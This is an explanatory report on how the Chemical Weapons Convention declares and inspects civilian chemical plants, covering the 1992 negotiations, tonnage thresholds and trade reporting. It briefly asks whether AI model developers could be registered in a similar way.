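# How the Chemical Weapons Convention Declares and Inspects Ordinary Chemical Plants, and Whether AI Developers Could Be Registered the Same Way

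## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the civilian chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty, bans its members from developing, making, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. It entered into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 member states. The only non-members are Israel, which has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan, which have not signed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, implements the treaty.

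For its first quarter-century, the OPCW oversaw the destruction of weapons that governments admitted to owning. Eight states declared a combined 72,304 tonnes, and the last of them, the United States, finished destroying its stock in July 2023 (OPCW, 2025). Old shells from the world wars still turn up, and the OPCW is still trying to establish the full extent of Syria's former weapons programme. But most of its inspections are now at industrial facilities unconnected to any known weapon, which accounted for 200 of the 229 inspections in 2024.

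### Why a weapons ban reaches ordinary plants

Many of the chemicals that a weapons programme would want are also ordinary commercial products. Phosgene, a choking gas that armies used in the First World War, is used to make polycarbonate and polyurethane plastics. Triethanolamine goes into shampoos, hand creams and detergents, but it is also a precursor, which the treaty defines as a chemical that reacts at some stage in the production of a toxic one. Both are on the treaty's Schedule 3, a list of chemicals that industry may make in bulk. According to the OPCW, 124 member states traded about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals across borders in 2023. That is nearly eight times the weight of all the chemical weapons that states have ever declared.

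The plants overlap as well. A plant that makes pesticides or additives for plastics may use some of the same equipment as one that could make poison gas, and the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* lists the repurposing of existing chemical facilities among the ways such weapons could come back. Conversion has worked in the other direction. Fourteen states declared 97 former weapons production facilities, and governments destroyed 74 of these and converted the other 23 to peaceful purposes. This makes it hard to treat civilian and military chemistry as two separate industries, though it doesn't prove that converting a civilian plant to make weapons is easy.

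Outlawing the chemicals or equipment that can be used to make chemical weapons would have shut down a good part of modern manufacturing. Article VI of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* therefore begins by giving members the right to produce, trade and use toxic chemicals for any purpose the Convention does not prohibit. It also requires the OPCW's staff to avoid undue intrusion into peaceful chemistry and to carry out checks in a way that does not hamper economic or technological development.

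### A ban defined by purpose

If the chemicals are legal, the ban has to attach to something else. It attaches to purpose. Under Article II a toxic chemical or a precursor is a chemical weapon unless it passes two tests:

1. Whoever holds it intends it for a permitted purpose.
2. Its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose.

"Toxic" covers anything whose chemical action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement. (Shells, spray tanks and other devices count as chemical weapons in their own right if someone specifically designed them to release toxic chemicals.)

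Lawyers call the first test the general purpose criterion. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls the second the principle of consistency. The second test is important because anyone can claim a good purpose. A laboratory that says it tests gas masks can justify keeping a few grams of nerve agent, but not a warehouse full of it. The type of chemical must also fit the purpose. In an example from the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, police may not use nerve gas to recapture escaped prisoners, even though law enforcement is a permitted purpose.

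This definition lets the ban cover chemicals that are on no list. According to the American analysis, the aim is to cover "all known and unknown, and future toxic chemicals" in types and quantities that nobody can justify. Chlorine, which disinfects drinking water, is on none of the treaty's schedules, but it becomes a chemical weapon once someone intends to choke people with it. The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed, were added to the schedules only on 7 June 2020, according to the treaty overview by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. The Convention had nonetheless forbidden their use as weapons since 1997. The schedules direct declarations and inspections, and the treaty explicitly states that they do not define chemical weapons. The U.S. government nevertheless expected most member states to refer to them when deciding what counts as a weapon.

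Inspectors can't check a ban by purpose just by looking, whereas finding a banned object is enough to show a violation. A tank of phosgene at a chemical works is lawful if the works uses it to make plastics and unlawful if someone plans to fill shells from it, though the gas is the same in both cases. Inspectors therefore need the owner's statement of what the phosgene is for and how much there is.

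A declaration commits the state, in advance and in writing, to an account of what happens at a given site. It turns a claim about intentions into claims about places, products and quantities, some of which can be proved false. Without the declared figures, inspectors would have nothing to compare a tank's contents with, though a wrong figure may be a clerical error and a correct one doesn't show what the owner will do next year.

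### Three schedules and a fourth group

The Convention's declaration requirements vary from plant to plant. Its Annex on Chemicals sorts the chemicals of concern into three schedules by weighing the danger each one poses to the treaty's purposes against how widely it is used for legitimate ones.

**Schedule 1** lists chemicals with little or no peaceful use, most of them developed or used as weapons. It includes sarin, mustard gas and ricin, the poison in castor beans. Doctors have, however, used one of the listed nitrogen mustards to treat cancer.

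**Schedule 2** lists chemicals that pose a significant risk as weapons or precursors and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Examples include thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and dyes, and dimethyl methylphosphonate, a flame retardant for plastics.

**Schedule 3** lists chemicals that also pose a risk but that industry may produce in large commercial quantities, such as phosgene and triethanolamine. Phosgene killed soldiers in great numbers, but it is on the least restrictive of the three lists because so many factories need it. The schedules therefore don't rank chemicals by toxicity or by how many people they have killed.

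These criteria are guidelines that states must take into account when they decide where a chemical belongs, and they leave room for judgement.

The fourth group is defined by a type of plant rather than a list of chemicals. The treaty calls these plants "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs). They make more than a set yearly tonnage of discrete organic chemicals that are on no schedule, and the threshold is lower for compounds containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine (PSF chemicals). A discrete organic chemical is any identifiable carbon compound except carbon's oxides and sulfides and the metal carbonates. The treaty covers these plants because of what they could make, rather than what they do make. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, describes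 them as facilities that may be capable of manufacturing materials related to chemical weapons.

This catch-all category covers far more facilities than the three schedules together. At the end of 2024 member states had 5,502 declarable facilities, and 4,617 of them, or 84 per cent, were OCPFs. Eighty states had at least one OCPF, while only 24 had a Schedule 1 facility. A plant that makes only chlorine still falls into none of the four groups, because chlorine is neither a scheduled chemical nor a carbon compound.

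The table shows how strict the regime is for each group. The duties come from Article VI, and the counts from the OPCW's report on 2024.

| Group | Main duties under Article VI | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 (share of those sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Limits on production, possession, transfer and use; systematic inspection and on-site instruments | 28 | 11 (39%) |
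| Schedule 2 | Data monitoring and on-site verification | 229 | 42 (18%) |
| Schedule 3 | Data monitoring and on-site verification | 374 | 10 (3%) |
| OCPFs | Data monitoring and "eventual" on-site verification | 4,441 | 137 (3%) |

Article VI uses the same words for Schedules 2 and 3, but the detailed rules in the treaty's Verification Annex are lighter for Schedule 3. For OCPFs alone, the article calls for "eventual" on-site verification and leaves the member states a way to decide later against such verification.

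Trade rules also loosen from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the Convention. They may still export Schedule 3 chemicals to those countries. According to the OPCW's figures for 2024, seven states declared that they had done so.

### From the company to The Hague

Every state that has joined the treaty belongs to the OPCW, which has three organs. The Conference of the States Parties is the governing body. It meets every year, and each member has one vote. The Executive Council, which has 41 seats, supervises the treaty's operation between those meetings. The rules for filling its seats give weight to the size of a country's chemical industry, so large producers usually have a seat. The Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff, which receives and assesses the declarations and sends out the inspectors.

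None of the three has direct authority over a company. The Convention binds states, and each state must extend the ban to the people and firms on its territory through its own criminal law. Each must also designate a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW on the state's behalf. A declaration therefore goes from the company to the National Authority before it reaches the OPCW in The Hague.

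Declaration starts with the firm, which has to work out whether its product is a scheduled chemical. This can be hard because several entries in the schedules cover whole families of related compounds. The OPCW publishes a reference book to help. According to *Handbook on Chemicals*, from India's National Authority CWC, the book's 2024 edition contains 2,236 scheduled chemicals that member states had declared by the end of 2023.

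The firm then reports to its own government. In Britain, the National Authority is part of the energy department and collects information from roughly 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). The 1996 Act requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to answer the Authority's questions and let OPCW inspectors in. American firms report to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls.

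The government compiles the returns and sends them to the OPCW. The declaration for a calendar year is due within 90 days of the year's end, so the deadline for 2025 was 31 March 2026 (OPCW, 2026). The UK sent its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025. Scheduled chemicals also require a forecast for the coming year, and the UK sent its forecasts for 2026 in August and September 2025.

The Technical Secretariat in The Hague assesses the declarations and chooses which sites to inspect. Most declared sites are open to inspection, but some are not, according to UK government guidance to firms, because the tonnage threshold for inspection can be higher than the threshold for declaration. The National Authority escorts inspection teams during their visits.

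Because of when declarations are due, the Secretariat works from old information for part of each year. BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, a guidance page for American industry, describes how the United States deals with this. A plant making unscheduled organic chemicals that expects to stay below the inspection threshold in 2026 can send in a form by 14 December. Without the form, inspectors might arrive in the first three months of 2027 based on figures from the previous declaration, before the new one has gone to The Hague.

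The OPCW reported that its Technical Secretariat had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by the end of August 2025. At the 2024 pace, however, inspectors would need about 32 years to visit every inspectable OCPF once. Each year the plants' owners file a short form declaring what the plants do, and nearly all of these declarations are presumably accurate. It is fair to ask whether such light oversight of a large and mostly innocent industry can reveal anything useful.

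The same question arises for artificial intelligence, where governments have begun to ask developers of large models to register or report. Like phosgene, an AI model has many legitimate uses and some dangerous ones, and inspecting it does not reveal what its owner intends to do with it. The difficulty is greatest with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and alter, and with fine-tuners, who train an existing model further to change what it does. If short declarations and a few inspections work for chemical plants, could a state or an international body oversee open-weight models and fine-tuners the same way?

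## How negotiators came to include ordinary chemical plants, 1980 to 1992

In June 1992, most of the Convention was ready, but the negotiating states still could not agree on rules for ordinary plants, which make no listed chemical. The chairman of the talks wrote the missing provisions himself, and they went into the Convention almost unchanged.

The talks took place in Geneva at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum for negotiating arms control treaties. The Conference set up a working group on chemical weapons in 1980 and in 1984 upgraded it to a committee with a mandate to negotiate a text. The first obstacle was whether foreign inspectors could enter a country at all. Ian Kenyon, in *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century* (2000), describes the deadlock of the 1970s: the Soviet bloc rejected on-site inspection, Western states insisted on it, and neutral and non-aligned states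 proposed relying on declarations.

In April 1984 George Bush, then the American vice-president, presented a draft treaty that would have let one member demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of another. Members could have demanded these inspections only at sites already under routine inspection and at sites that a government owned or controlled. Because the state owned every factory in the Soviet Union, the draft would have opened all of them to challenge inspections, but few factories in the United States.

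The deadlock broke in August 1987, when the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted challenge inspections with no right of refusal. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the talks produced around 1990 by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), attributes this shift to internal changes in the socialist states. After that, negotiators mostly argued about which sites inspectors should see and how much they could see there.

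### Listed chemicals or capable plants

If inspectors visited only plants that make listed chemicals, a government that wanted to cheat would have good reason to do it at a plant that makes none of them. Kenyon records the argument that many plants are flexible enough to make a wide variety of chemicals. Negotiators called these plants "capable" facilities. Opponents of declaring them argued that this would burden the system with large volumes of data for little benefit.

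Around 1990 some delegations, mainly Western ones, still thought the routine inspections in the draft had gaps, according to UNIDIR. A few also doubted that challenge inspections would fill them, because someone has to suspect a site before requesting one, and a violation might never arouse suspicion. The usual test of adequate verification was whether inspectors could detect a "militarily significant" violation, but states could not agree on what quantity was significant, because the answer depends on a country's location, whom it fears and how useful it thinks chemical weapons are.

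Negotiators considered two other ways of picking out capable plants before they settled on tonnage. One was a fourth schedule, listing further chemicals whose makers might pose a threat. The other was a list of production processes, and every site using one of them would have had to declare it. Kenyon does not explain why they dropped these ideas, but both have fairly clear drawbacks. A plant could avoid a fourth schedule, like the first three, by making unlisted chemicals. Declaring processes would have revealed something to outsiders about how a plant works, which firms tend to keep private. Total output of organic chemicals is a much cruder measure of capability, but a company already knows the figure.

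The committee's chairman summed up the dispute in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), issued four days after his draft. He wrote that the extreme positions were known as "deep and narrow", "broad and shallow" and "nothing beyond Schedule 3 facilities". Deep and narrow meant thorough checks on a few plants, and broad and shallow meant light checks on many. Under the last option, a plant with no scheduled chemicals would have had no duties.

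The note does not list which countries held these positions, and the dispute was not simply one bloc against another. Western delegations complained most about gaps in the system, but UNIDIR reports that they also worried most about losing trade secrets, because their chemical firms were private and competed through research.

Several developing countries had a different worry, that a rival might use inspections to embarrass them or gather intelligence. Argentina, Brazil, India, Yugoslavia and China pressed this point particularly about challenge inspections. On 4 June 1992, twelve states submitted a joint paper on Article VI, which covers industry. The UN (1992) catalogue lists them as Algeria, China, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Iran, Kenya, Mexico, Myanmar, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Zaire.

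The chairman wrote that his rules for Schedule 3 reflected the essence of the twelve's paper. Those rules covered firms that produce a Schedule 3 chemical but not firms that only use one. They set the inspection threshold near the high end of the figures under discussion and largely limited inspectors to the declared plant. He added that a number of delegations had consistently questioned these features. This suggests that the twelve wanted lighter rules for bulk chemicals than others did, though it doesn't show what each of the twelve thought about capable plants.

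### What the chemical industry asked for

The chemical industry began to participate actively in the talks only in 1986, according to *Genesis and Historical Development* by India's National Authority. UNIDIR attributes the timing to the pace of the negotiations, which sped up in 1986 and 1987 until a treaty suddenly looked possible.

On 12 October 1987 the board of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented about 90 per cent of American chemical manufacturing, announced its support for the planned treaty and urged the U.S. government to press for protection of confidential business information. It opposed expanding the checks then planned to ensure that industry was not making weapons, and said that a foolproof routine system was not feasible. The European and Japanese associations expressed similar views. On its face, the American position ruled out a search for plants capable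 of making weapons.

Kenyon writes that the chemical industry's leaders decided early on that, for public relations reasons, they needed to be seen as supporting the Convention and having no part in making chemical weapons. UNIDIR calls this a hard choice because inspections would mean extra work and cost and some risk of losing valuable secrets.

Governments needed the firms' support too, because most states would have to pass laws to let foreign inspectors onto private premises, and an industry that felt ignored could lobby against those laws. UNIDIR saw the consultations partly as a way to prevent opposition in national parliaments. The firms also had practical knowledge, and their associations advised on how companies could report data and how inspectors should handle confidential material.

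In the last week of June 1989, the American, Canadian, Australian, European and Japanese chemical industry associations met negotiators in Geneva. That September, the Australian government hosted a larger government-industry conference in Canberra. According to UNIDIR, the conference led the world's chemical industry to jointly express support for the treaty for the first time. The statement made it harder for any government to claim that its firms could not tolerate a ban. It is weaker evidence that firms had accepted inspections at plants making unlisted chemicals, because negotiators were still arguing about those plants nearly three years later.

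### Trying inspections out

Governments also ran trial inspections with firms in their own countries to test the procedures in the "rolling text", the draft treaty that negotiators kept updating. These trials let both sides see how the draft rules on access and confidentiality would work in a real factory.

One of the later trials covered a plant in the disputed category. In February 1992 Australia submitted a paper to the Conference on Disarmament on a trial inspection of a "Schedule 3/other relevant facility", together with a survey of its chemical industry. The survey was relevant to a basic problem with wide coverage, which is that a state can't declare its capable plants until it knows where they are. Canada and the Netherlands, and later Spain, rehearsed challenge inspections instead.

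A national trial can show whether an inspection visit is practical and whether a company can protect its secrets during one. It is a poor test of whether inspectors would catch a cheat, because the host is cooperating and has no violation to hide. The trials did not settle the argument about scope either. In his explanatory note, the chairman wrote of "inherent limitations in the hypothetical search for rigid solutions" to practical problems that would emerge only once the treaty was running. He therefore wanted to keep the rules simple and leave room to change them.

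The inspection rules in his draft nonetheless address the industry's main worry. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), dated 22 June, gives the inspected state the right to manage inspectors' access to an ordinary plant. If inspectors ask to see other parts of the site, they and the state must agree on the extent of access. Inspectors may see records only if both sides agree that doing so would help, and they may send samples to an outside laboratory only with the state's consent.

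### The chairman's compromise

In June 1991 the Conference on Disarmament (1991) told its chemical weapons committee to strive for a final agreement by 1992. A working group under Sylwin Gizowski of Poland took up verification in the chemical industry that year, and an Australian, Morris, chaired the work on verification in 1992. By June 1992 most states accepted separate rules for Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and other plants, but they had not settled what the rules for other plants would contain.

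A chemical works often contains several plants on one site, and negotiators argued over whether a state should declare the site or each plant. The explanatory note describes this as a technical question that acquired "a surprising political prominence". The chairman used both units. States would declare sites, which spared them the paperwork of listing every plant, and inspectors would concentrate on particular plants within a site, which limited the interference.

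On scope he drew two conclusions. It might not be possible to answer practical questions about a future system in advance, and this was no excuse for rushing to the lowest common denominator. He therefore gave the advocates of wide coverage their list at once and made the inspections wait. In the June draft the sequence ran as follows:

1. Within 30 days of joining, each state sends in a list of plant sites above set tonnages, with each site's name, owner, address and main activities, the approximate number of relevant plants, and output in broad ranges. It updates the list every year.
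2. In the third year after the treaty enters into force, the Director-General, who heads the Technical Secretariat, reports on experience with the lists and with inspections at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites.
3. At its regular session that year, the Conference of the States Parties decides on what basis members may propose sites for inspection. It may also decide how to divide inspection effort between plants making PSF chemicals and the rest.
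4. Inspections start at the beginning of the fourth year "unless the Conference … decides otherwise".
5. The first review conference re-examines these rules as part of a review of the whole industry regime, and recommends improvements.

The wording of the fourth step mattered because inspections would begin unless the member states decided against them. Opponents would have to win a decision to stop inspections, whereas if the wording had required a decision to start them, opponents could have blocked them by preventing one.

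The Conference on Disarmament's revised draft of 10 August 1992 kept this sequence. It assigned the review to the "first special session of the Conference" instead of the "first review Conference", but this looks like a change of name, because both versions refer to the same paragraph of Article VIII. Paragraphs 22 to 26 of Part IX of the Convention's Verification Annex have the August wording. The Conference on Disarmament sent the finished treaty to the United Nations on 3 September, and 130 states signed it in Paris the following January. The Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, so the fourth year began on 29 April 2000.

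### What each side got

States that wanted wide coverage got a register of plants with no scheduled chemicals and inspections that would follow by default, but the checks on those plants would be limited. The explanatory note lists the concessions that balanced the wide scope, including a declaration threshold the chairman considered high (200 tonnes a year for most organic chemicals), limited access for inspectors, light rules for Schedule 3, and help from the Secretariat for states that struggled to compile their lists. The draft also capped the number of visits a country could receive each year. States that wanted little coverage got three years to see how the lists worked and a chance to call off the inspections.

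Trade gave some of the doubters another reason to accept broad inspections. Industrial countries coordinated their export controls on weapons precursors through the Australia Group, an informal body. At an international conference in Paris in January 1989, most non-aligned states criticised efforts to control the spread of chemicals and technology as discriminatory, according to UNIDIR. The chairman linked this complaint to industry inspections. Under his Article XI, members were not to keep restrictions on peaceful chemical trade that were inconsistent with the treaty's purpose. He argued that as the treaty succeeded in ruling out chemical weapons, separate controls meant to curb their spread would lose their legitimacy among members. A country that wanted freer trade in chemicals could therefore see broad inspections as a step towards it, though the treaty set no date for lifting any control.

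Wide routine coverage could also reassure states that feared political abuse of challenge inspections. The Secretariat would pick ordinary plants at random, with some weighting, so a visit would not imply an accusation. The chairman hoped that smooth routine inspections would greatly reduce the need for challenge inspections, which would remain as a last resort.

The final terms were broader than the American association had wanted in 1987 but demanded little of most firms. An ordinary plant would report its output only in wide ranges, and inspectors would not come to check for the first three years. According to Kenyon, industry inspections became acceptable because the International Atomic Energy Agency was already inspecting nuclear plants, which gave negotiators a working precedent, and because the Convention's confidentiality rules addressed the fear of losing secrets.

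## What plants must declare, and how states have filed since 1997

The 1992 compromise consists mainly of a few tonnage thresholds in Parts VIII and IX of the Convention's Verification Annex, which cover Schedule 3 chemicals and OCPFs. The state must report a plant site to the OPCW every year if it exceeds the declaration threshold, and inspectors may visit the site if it exceeds the inspection threshold.

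National Authorities apply these rules using the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013*, which the organisation revised in January 2022. The handbook has no legal force. It brings together the treaty's requirements, member states' later decisions on how to read them, and the errors that governments and firms commonly make. It is more than 300 pages long, which suggests that the tonnage rules need a lot of interpretation.

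### Schedule 3 plants

A state must declare a plant site if a plant there made more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the previous calendar year, or is expected to in the next one. Only production counts, so the state doesn't have to declare a shampoo factory that buys 1,000 tonnes of triethanolamine a year and blends it into its products, but it must declare the site where the triethanolamine was made.

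The state reports each Schedule 3 site twice a year, in the annual declaration of past production and in a forecast due 60 days before the new year starts. If the firm later decides to make another Schedule 3 chemical, or expects to move into a higher output range, the state must report the change at least five days before the new activity begins.

The declaration gives the site's name, operator and location, and the main activities of its plants. It also names each Schedule 3 chemical, with the purpose of production and the approximate output, given as one of five ranges from 30–200 tonnes to above 100,000 tonnes. Inspectors may visit a site if its yearly output of Schedule 3 chemicals exceeds 200 tonnes, counting only those chemicals with more than 30 tonnes of output each. A site can pass either threshold on its forecast output alone.

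When a state joins, it must also declare every site that has made any quantity of a Schedule 3 chemical for weapons since 1 January 1946. It must say what the site does now and, if it knows, where the chemical went.

### Other chemical production facilities

Part IX is short. Its text, in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, has 26 numbered paragraphs. There are two ways for a site with no scheduled chemicals to qualify for the list:

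1. The whole site made more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals (DOCs) by synthesis in the previous calendar year.
2. At least one plant on the site made more than 30 tonnes of a single PSF chemical by synthesis in that year.

Any site that must be declared under the first rule is also open to inspection, because the declaration and inspection thresholds are the same. A site that qualifies only under the second rule is open to inspection if one of its plants made more than 200 tonnes of a PSF chemical.

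For each site, the state gives the name, operator, exact location, main activities and approximate number of plants making these chemicals. It describes the main activities with product codes adapted from a standard classification of traded goods. It reports total output in one of three ranges: under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000, or above 10,000. If the site has PSF plants, the state also gives their number and reports each one's PSF output in one of four ranges.

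States don't have to name any chemicals on the form or describe a plant's customers, equipment or capacity, although they may attach extra information. According to the OPCW handbook, declarations contain so little information that the Technical Secretariat usually can't tell whether a site needed to be declared until inspectors arrive.

States file no forecast for OCPFs either. A plant that started up in January 2025 and passed 200 tonnes of production that spring would first appear in a declaration due on 31 March 2026, nearly 15 months after it started. A new Schedule 3 plant, by contrast, should appear in a declaration before it starts up.

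The Secretariat must send these lists, including the names, locations, activities and numbers of plants, to any member state that asks. States can mark the confidentiality of each entry on the form, and the OPCW treats unmarked entries as unclassified unless the state indicates otherwise.

### What counts as making an organic chemical

The word "produced" causes much of the difficulty for firms. The Convention defines production as forming a chemical through a chemical reaction. A company that buys the active ingredient of a pesticide, dilutes it and bottles it may well say that it produces pesticides, but under the Convention it only processes them, and an OCPF declaration doesn't cover processing. According to the OPCW handbook, misreadings like this have caused a large proportion of the unnecessary inspections at OCPFs.

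Several exclusions narrow the group further:

- Polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics, do not count. The small molecules that a site links together to make them do count if they are DOCs, so two factories selling the same plastic can have different duties, depending on whether they make or buy the starting material.
- Compounds of only carbon and a metal do not count. Cyanide salts do, although chemists usually class them as inorganic.
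- Sulfuric acid and other compounds without carbon are not PSF chemicals, whatever else they contain. Firms often get this wrong.

Sites that make only hydrocarbons (compounds of just carbon and hydrogen) or only explosives are also exempt, but the exemption applies to the site, not the chemical. A petrochemical works that makes 500,000 tonnes of hydrocarbons a year and nothing else does not have to be declared. If it also makes five tonnes of an alcohol by synthesis, it loses the exemption, all its hydrocarbons count towards the total, and the state must declare it in the top output range. Some National Authorities and plant staff have assumed that hydrocarbons never count, and so have declared too few plants or too low a range.

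Many products take several reactions to make, and the rules for adding up the output of each step also depend on how the site is laid out. Suppose a firm makes 120 tonnes of an intermediate and turns all of it into 120 tonnes of a final product, and both are DOCs. If a single plant does all the work, only the final product counts, and at 120 tonnes the site is below the threshold. If one plant makes the intermediate and a second plant on the same site converts it, both amounts count, so the total is 240 tonnes and the site is open to inspection. The handbook lists the distinction between a "plant" and a "unit" within a plant among the most common sources of confusion.

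In May 2000 the member states agreed that nobody need declare a mixture containing 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical. Above that level, only the weight of the chemical itself counts, so 100 tonnes of a mixture that is 40 per cent triethanolamine counts as 40 tonnes. A plant that makes 1,000 tonnes of a mixture at 30 per cent therefore declares nothing, though it has made 300 tonnes of the Schedule 3 chemical. At 31 per cent it must declare 310 tonnes, and inspectors may visit. The cut-off for the more dangerous part of Schedule 2 is much lower, at 1 per cent, with some relief for small quantities between 1 and 10 per cent. DOCs have no cut-off, so a firm must count what it makes however dilute it is.

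The phrase "by synthesis" has caused a longer argument, because yeast and bacteria make organic chemicals too. Ethanol is a DOC, and a large distillery makes far more than 200 tonnes of it. In December 1997 the member states agreed that production of scheduled chemicals includes reactions carried out by living organisms or biological molecules such as enzymes. The agreement did not cover unscheduled chemicals, and Part IX qualifies production with the words "by synthesis", which Part VIII does not use.

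On a narrow reading, the extra words must mean something, and their natural meaning is ordinary chemical manufacture, so distilleries, breweries and biofuel plants stay off the list. On a wide reading, the method is irrelevant because the product is the same molecule either way. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, has favoured the wide reading and argued that any process designed to form a chemical should count. The practical objection is that this could add a great many fermentation plants that have little bearing on chemical weapons. But under the narrow reading, more plants could drop off the list over time as firms replace chemical steps with enzymes or engineered microbes, even if they sell the same products.

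### Four invented sites

The table applies the rules to four imaginary sites. Each makes nothing else that counts under the rules, is expected to produce the same amount next year, and sells its products undiluted. The two DOCs at the first site contain no phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

| Output in the past year | How it compares with the thresholds | Declared? | Open to inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|
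| 150 tonnes of one DOC and 60 tonnes of another | 210 tonnes in total, above the 200-tonne threshold for a site | Yes | Yes |
| 40 tonnes of one PSF chemical, in one plant | Above 30 tonnes, below 200 | Yes | No |
| 25 tonnes each of two PSF chemicals | Neither is above 30 tonnes, and the total of 50 is below 200 | No | No |
| 31 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical | Above 30 tonnes, below 200 | Yes | No |

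At the first site neither chemical would matter alone, but the 200-tonne threshold applies to the sum of everything the site makes.

The state doesn't declare the third site, even though it makes 50 tonnes of PSF chemicals, ten more than the second. Under the OPCW handbook's guidance on the form, the 30-tonne threshold applies to each PSF chemical separately, so a plant making smaller amounts of several is not a PSF plant even if they add up to more. A site making 29 tonnes each of six PSF chemicals would produce 174 tonnes in total and still not be declared. Another 29 tonnes of a seventh would bring the total to 203 tonnes, and the state would have to declare the site. It would be declared as an ordinary DOC site with no PSF plants, because PSF chemicals are a kind of DOC and count towards the 200-tonne threshold.

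The thresholds measure bulk, so they pick up a plant that makes one product all year more readily than a plant of the same size that switches between many. This is odd, because negotiators created the category to catch flexible plants. But a lower threshold, or one based on total PSF output, would have brought in many more small firms.

The fourth site shows how Schedule 3 differs in practice. If it produced one tonne less, it would have no duties. At its current output, the state must name the chemical and its purpose and file a forecast each autumn, even though the Schedule 3 rules do not allow routine inspections of the plant.

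### Reporting trade

For each Schedule 3 chemical, the government also declares how much the whole country produced, imported and exported in the past year, and how much it traded with each other country. These national totals don't identify companies or shipments. The government has to declare imports or exports of a chemical only if the country's total for the year exceeds 30 tonnes. It must then list every trading partner, but it can enter any amount below the threshold as "<30 tonnes".

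Countries with no declarable plants therefore also file. For 2024, Mauritius and Sri Lanka each filed only a national total for Schedule 3. Britain reported no declarable Schedule 3 plant sites in 2024 but still had Schedule 3 totals to file.

Exports to the few countries outside the Convention need a further document, an end-use certificate. The buyer's government must certify, before the shipment leaves, that:

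- the buyer will use the chemical only for permitted purposes;
- nobody will transfer it onward;
- the type and quantity are as stated;
- the end uses are as stated;
- the named end users, at the given addresses, will receive it.

If the importer is a trading firm, it has to identify the customers who will use the chemical. Mixtures with 30 per cent or less of the chemical need no certificate, and neither do consumer goods packaged for individual use. The exporting country keeps the certificates, and nobody has to send them to The Hague. The Secretariat can see that a state declared an export to a non-member, but it does not routinely see the certificate that made the export lawful.

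Unlike plant declarations, trade figures can in principle be checked against a second government's report, because the exporting and importing members each report the same transfer separately. The Secretariat compares the figures and writes to both governments when they differ. Mismatches are common enough that the OPCW handbook calls them a major and long-standing issue and devotes an annex to them.

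Most of the causes it lists are mundane. If a ship leaves in December and docks in January, the two states record the same cargo in different years. One government may count a weak mixture that the other leaves out. If a firm exports 400 tonnes of a solution containing 25 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical, an exporting state that follows the agreed 30 per cent cut-off reports nothing, but an importing state with a lower cut-off reports 100 tonnes. Traders and customs officers may not know about the reporting duty, and clerks confuse kilograms with tonnes.

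Governments also disagreed about what an import was. If a cargo crosses a third country, the exporter might name that country as the destination while the final buyer names the exporter as the source. In 2008 the member states adopted voluntary guidelines that define imports and exports as physical movements between countries, excluding transit. The guidelines explicitly let each government choose how it gathers the data. One may rely on customs records, another on export licences and a third on returns from companies, and these sources don't always cover the same trade.

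A mismatch can arise even when everybody follows the rules. A country might export 500 tonnes of a chemical, including 25 tonnes to a neighbour that buys none from anyone else. The exporter lists the neighbour at "<30 tonnes", but the neighbour reports nothing because its total is under the threshold.

When two governments' declarations differ, the figures alone don't show which is wrong. The handbook advises a government to check its own declaration first, then look for the same pattern in earlier years, compare the data with customs or licensing records, go back to the companies, and finally consult the other government. The declared totals leave out company names, so only the National Authorities can trace a gap to a particular shipment. Comparing declarations is a weak way to detect diversion because gaps have so many innocent explanations, and a diverted cargo would at first look much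 like a clerical error.

### National laws and the late American start

A government can report only what its firms tell it, and it needs a law to require them to provide the data. The OPCW handbook's list of causes of trade mismatches starts with a lack of national legislation that would let the National Authority collect the data. This lack of legislation also affects plant declarations, most of all in countries where the chemical industry is privately owned.

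The United States was the largest early example of late filing. It ratified the Convention days before the treaty entered into force, so its first industry declaration was due 30 days after entry into force, by 29 May 1997. But no US law required private companies to report until Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998, and the Commerce Department did not issue the regulations telling firms what to file until December 1999. By then the declaration was more than two and a half years overdue.

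The delay undercut the trial period agreed in 1992, because the list from one of the world's biggest chemical industries was missing for nearly all of the three years before inspections of ordinary plants began. Even a willing government with a cooperative industry couldn't produce the list until it had the legal power to demand the information.

Once the laws exist, the National Authority does most of the work. India's National Authority counted 679 declared facilities in 2024, about one in eight of the world's total if it counts facilities the same way as the OPCW. Britain has a much smaller industry, but its National Authority still contacts about 350 organisations a year. Firms' output changes from year to year, and the authority can't know whose output crossed a threshold in the previous year until it asks.

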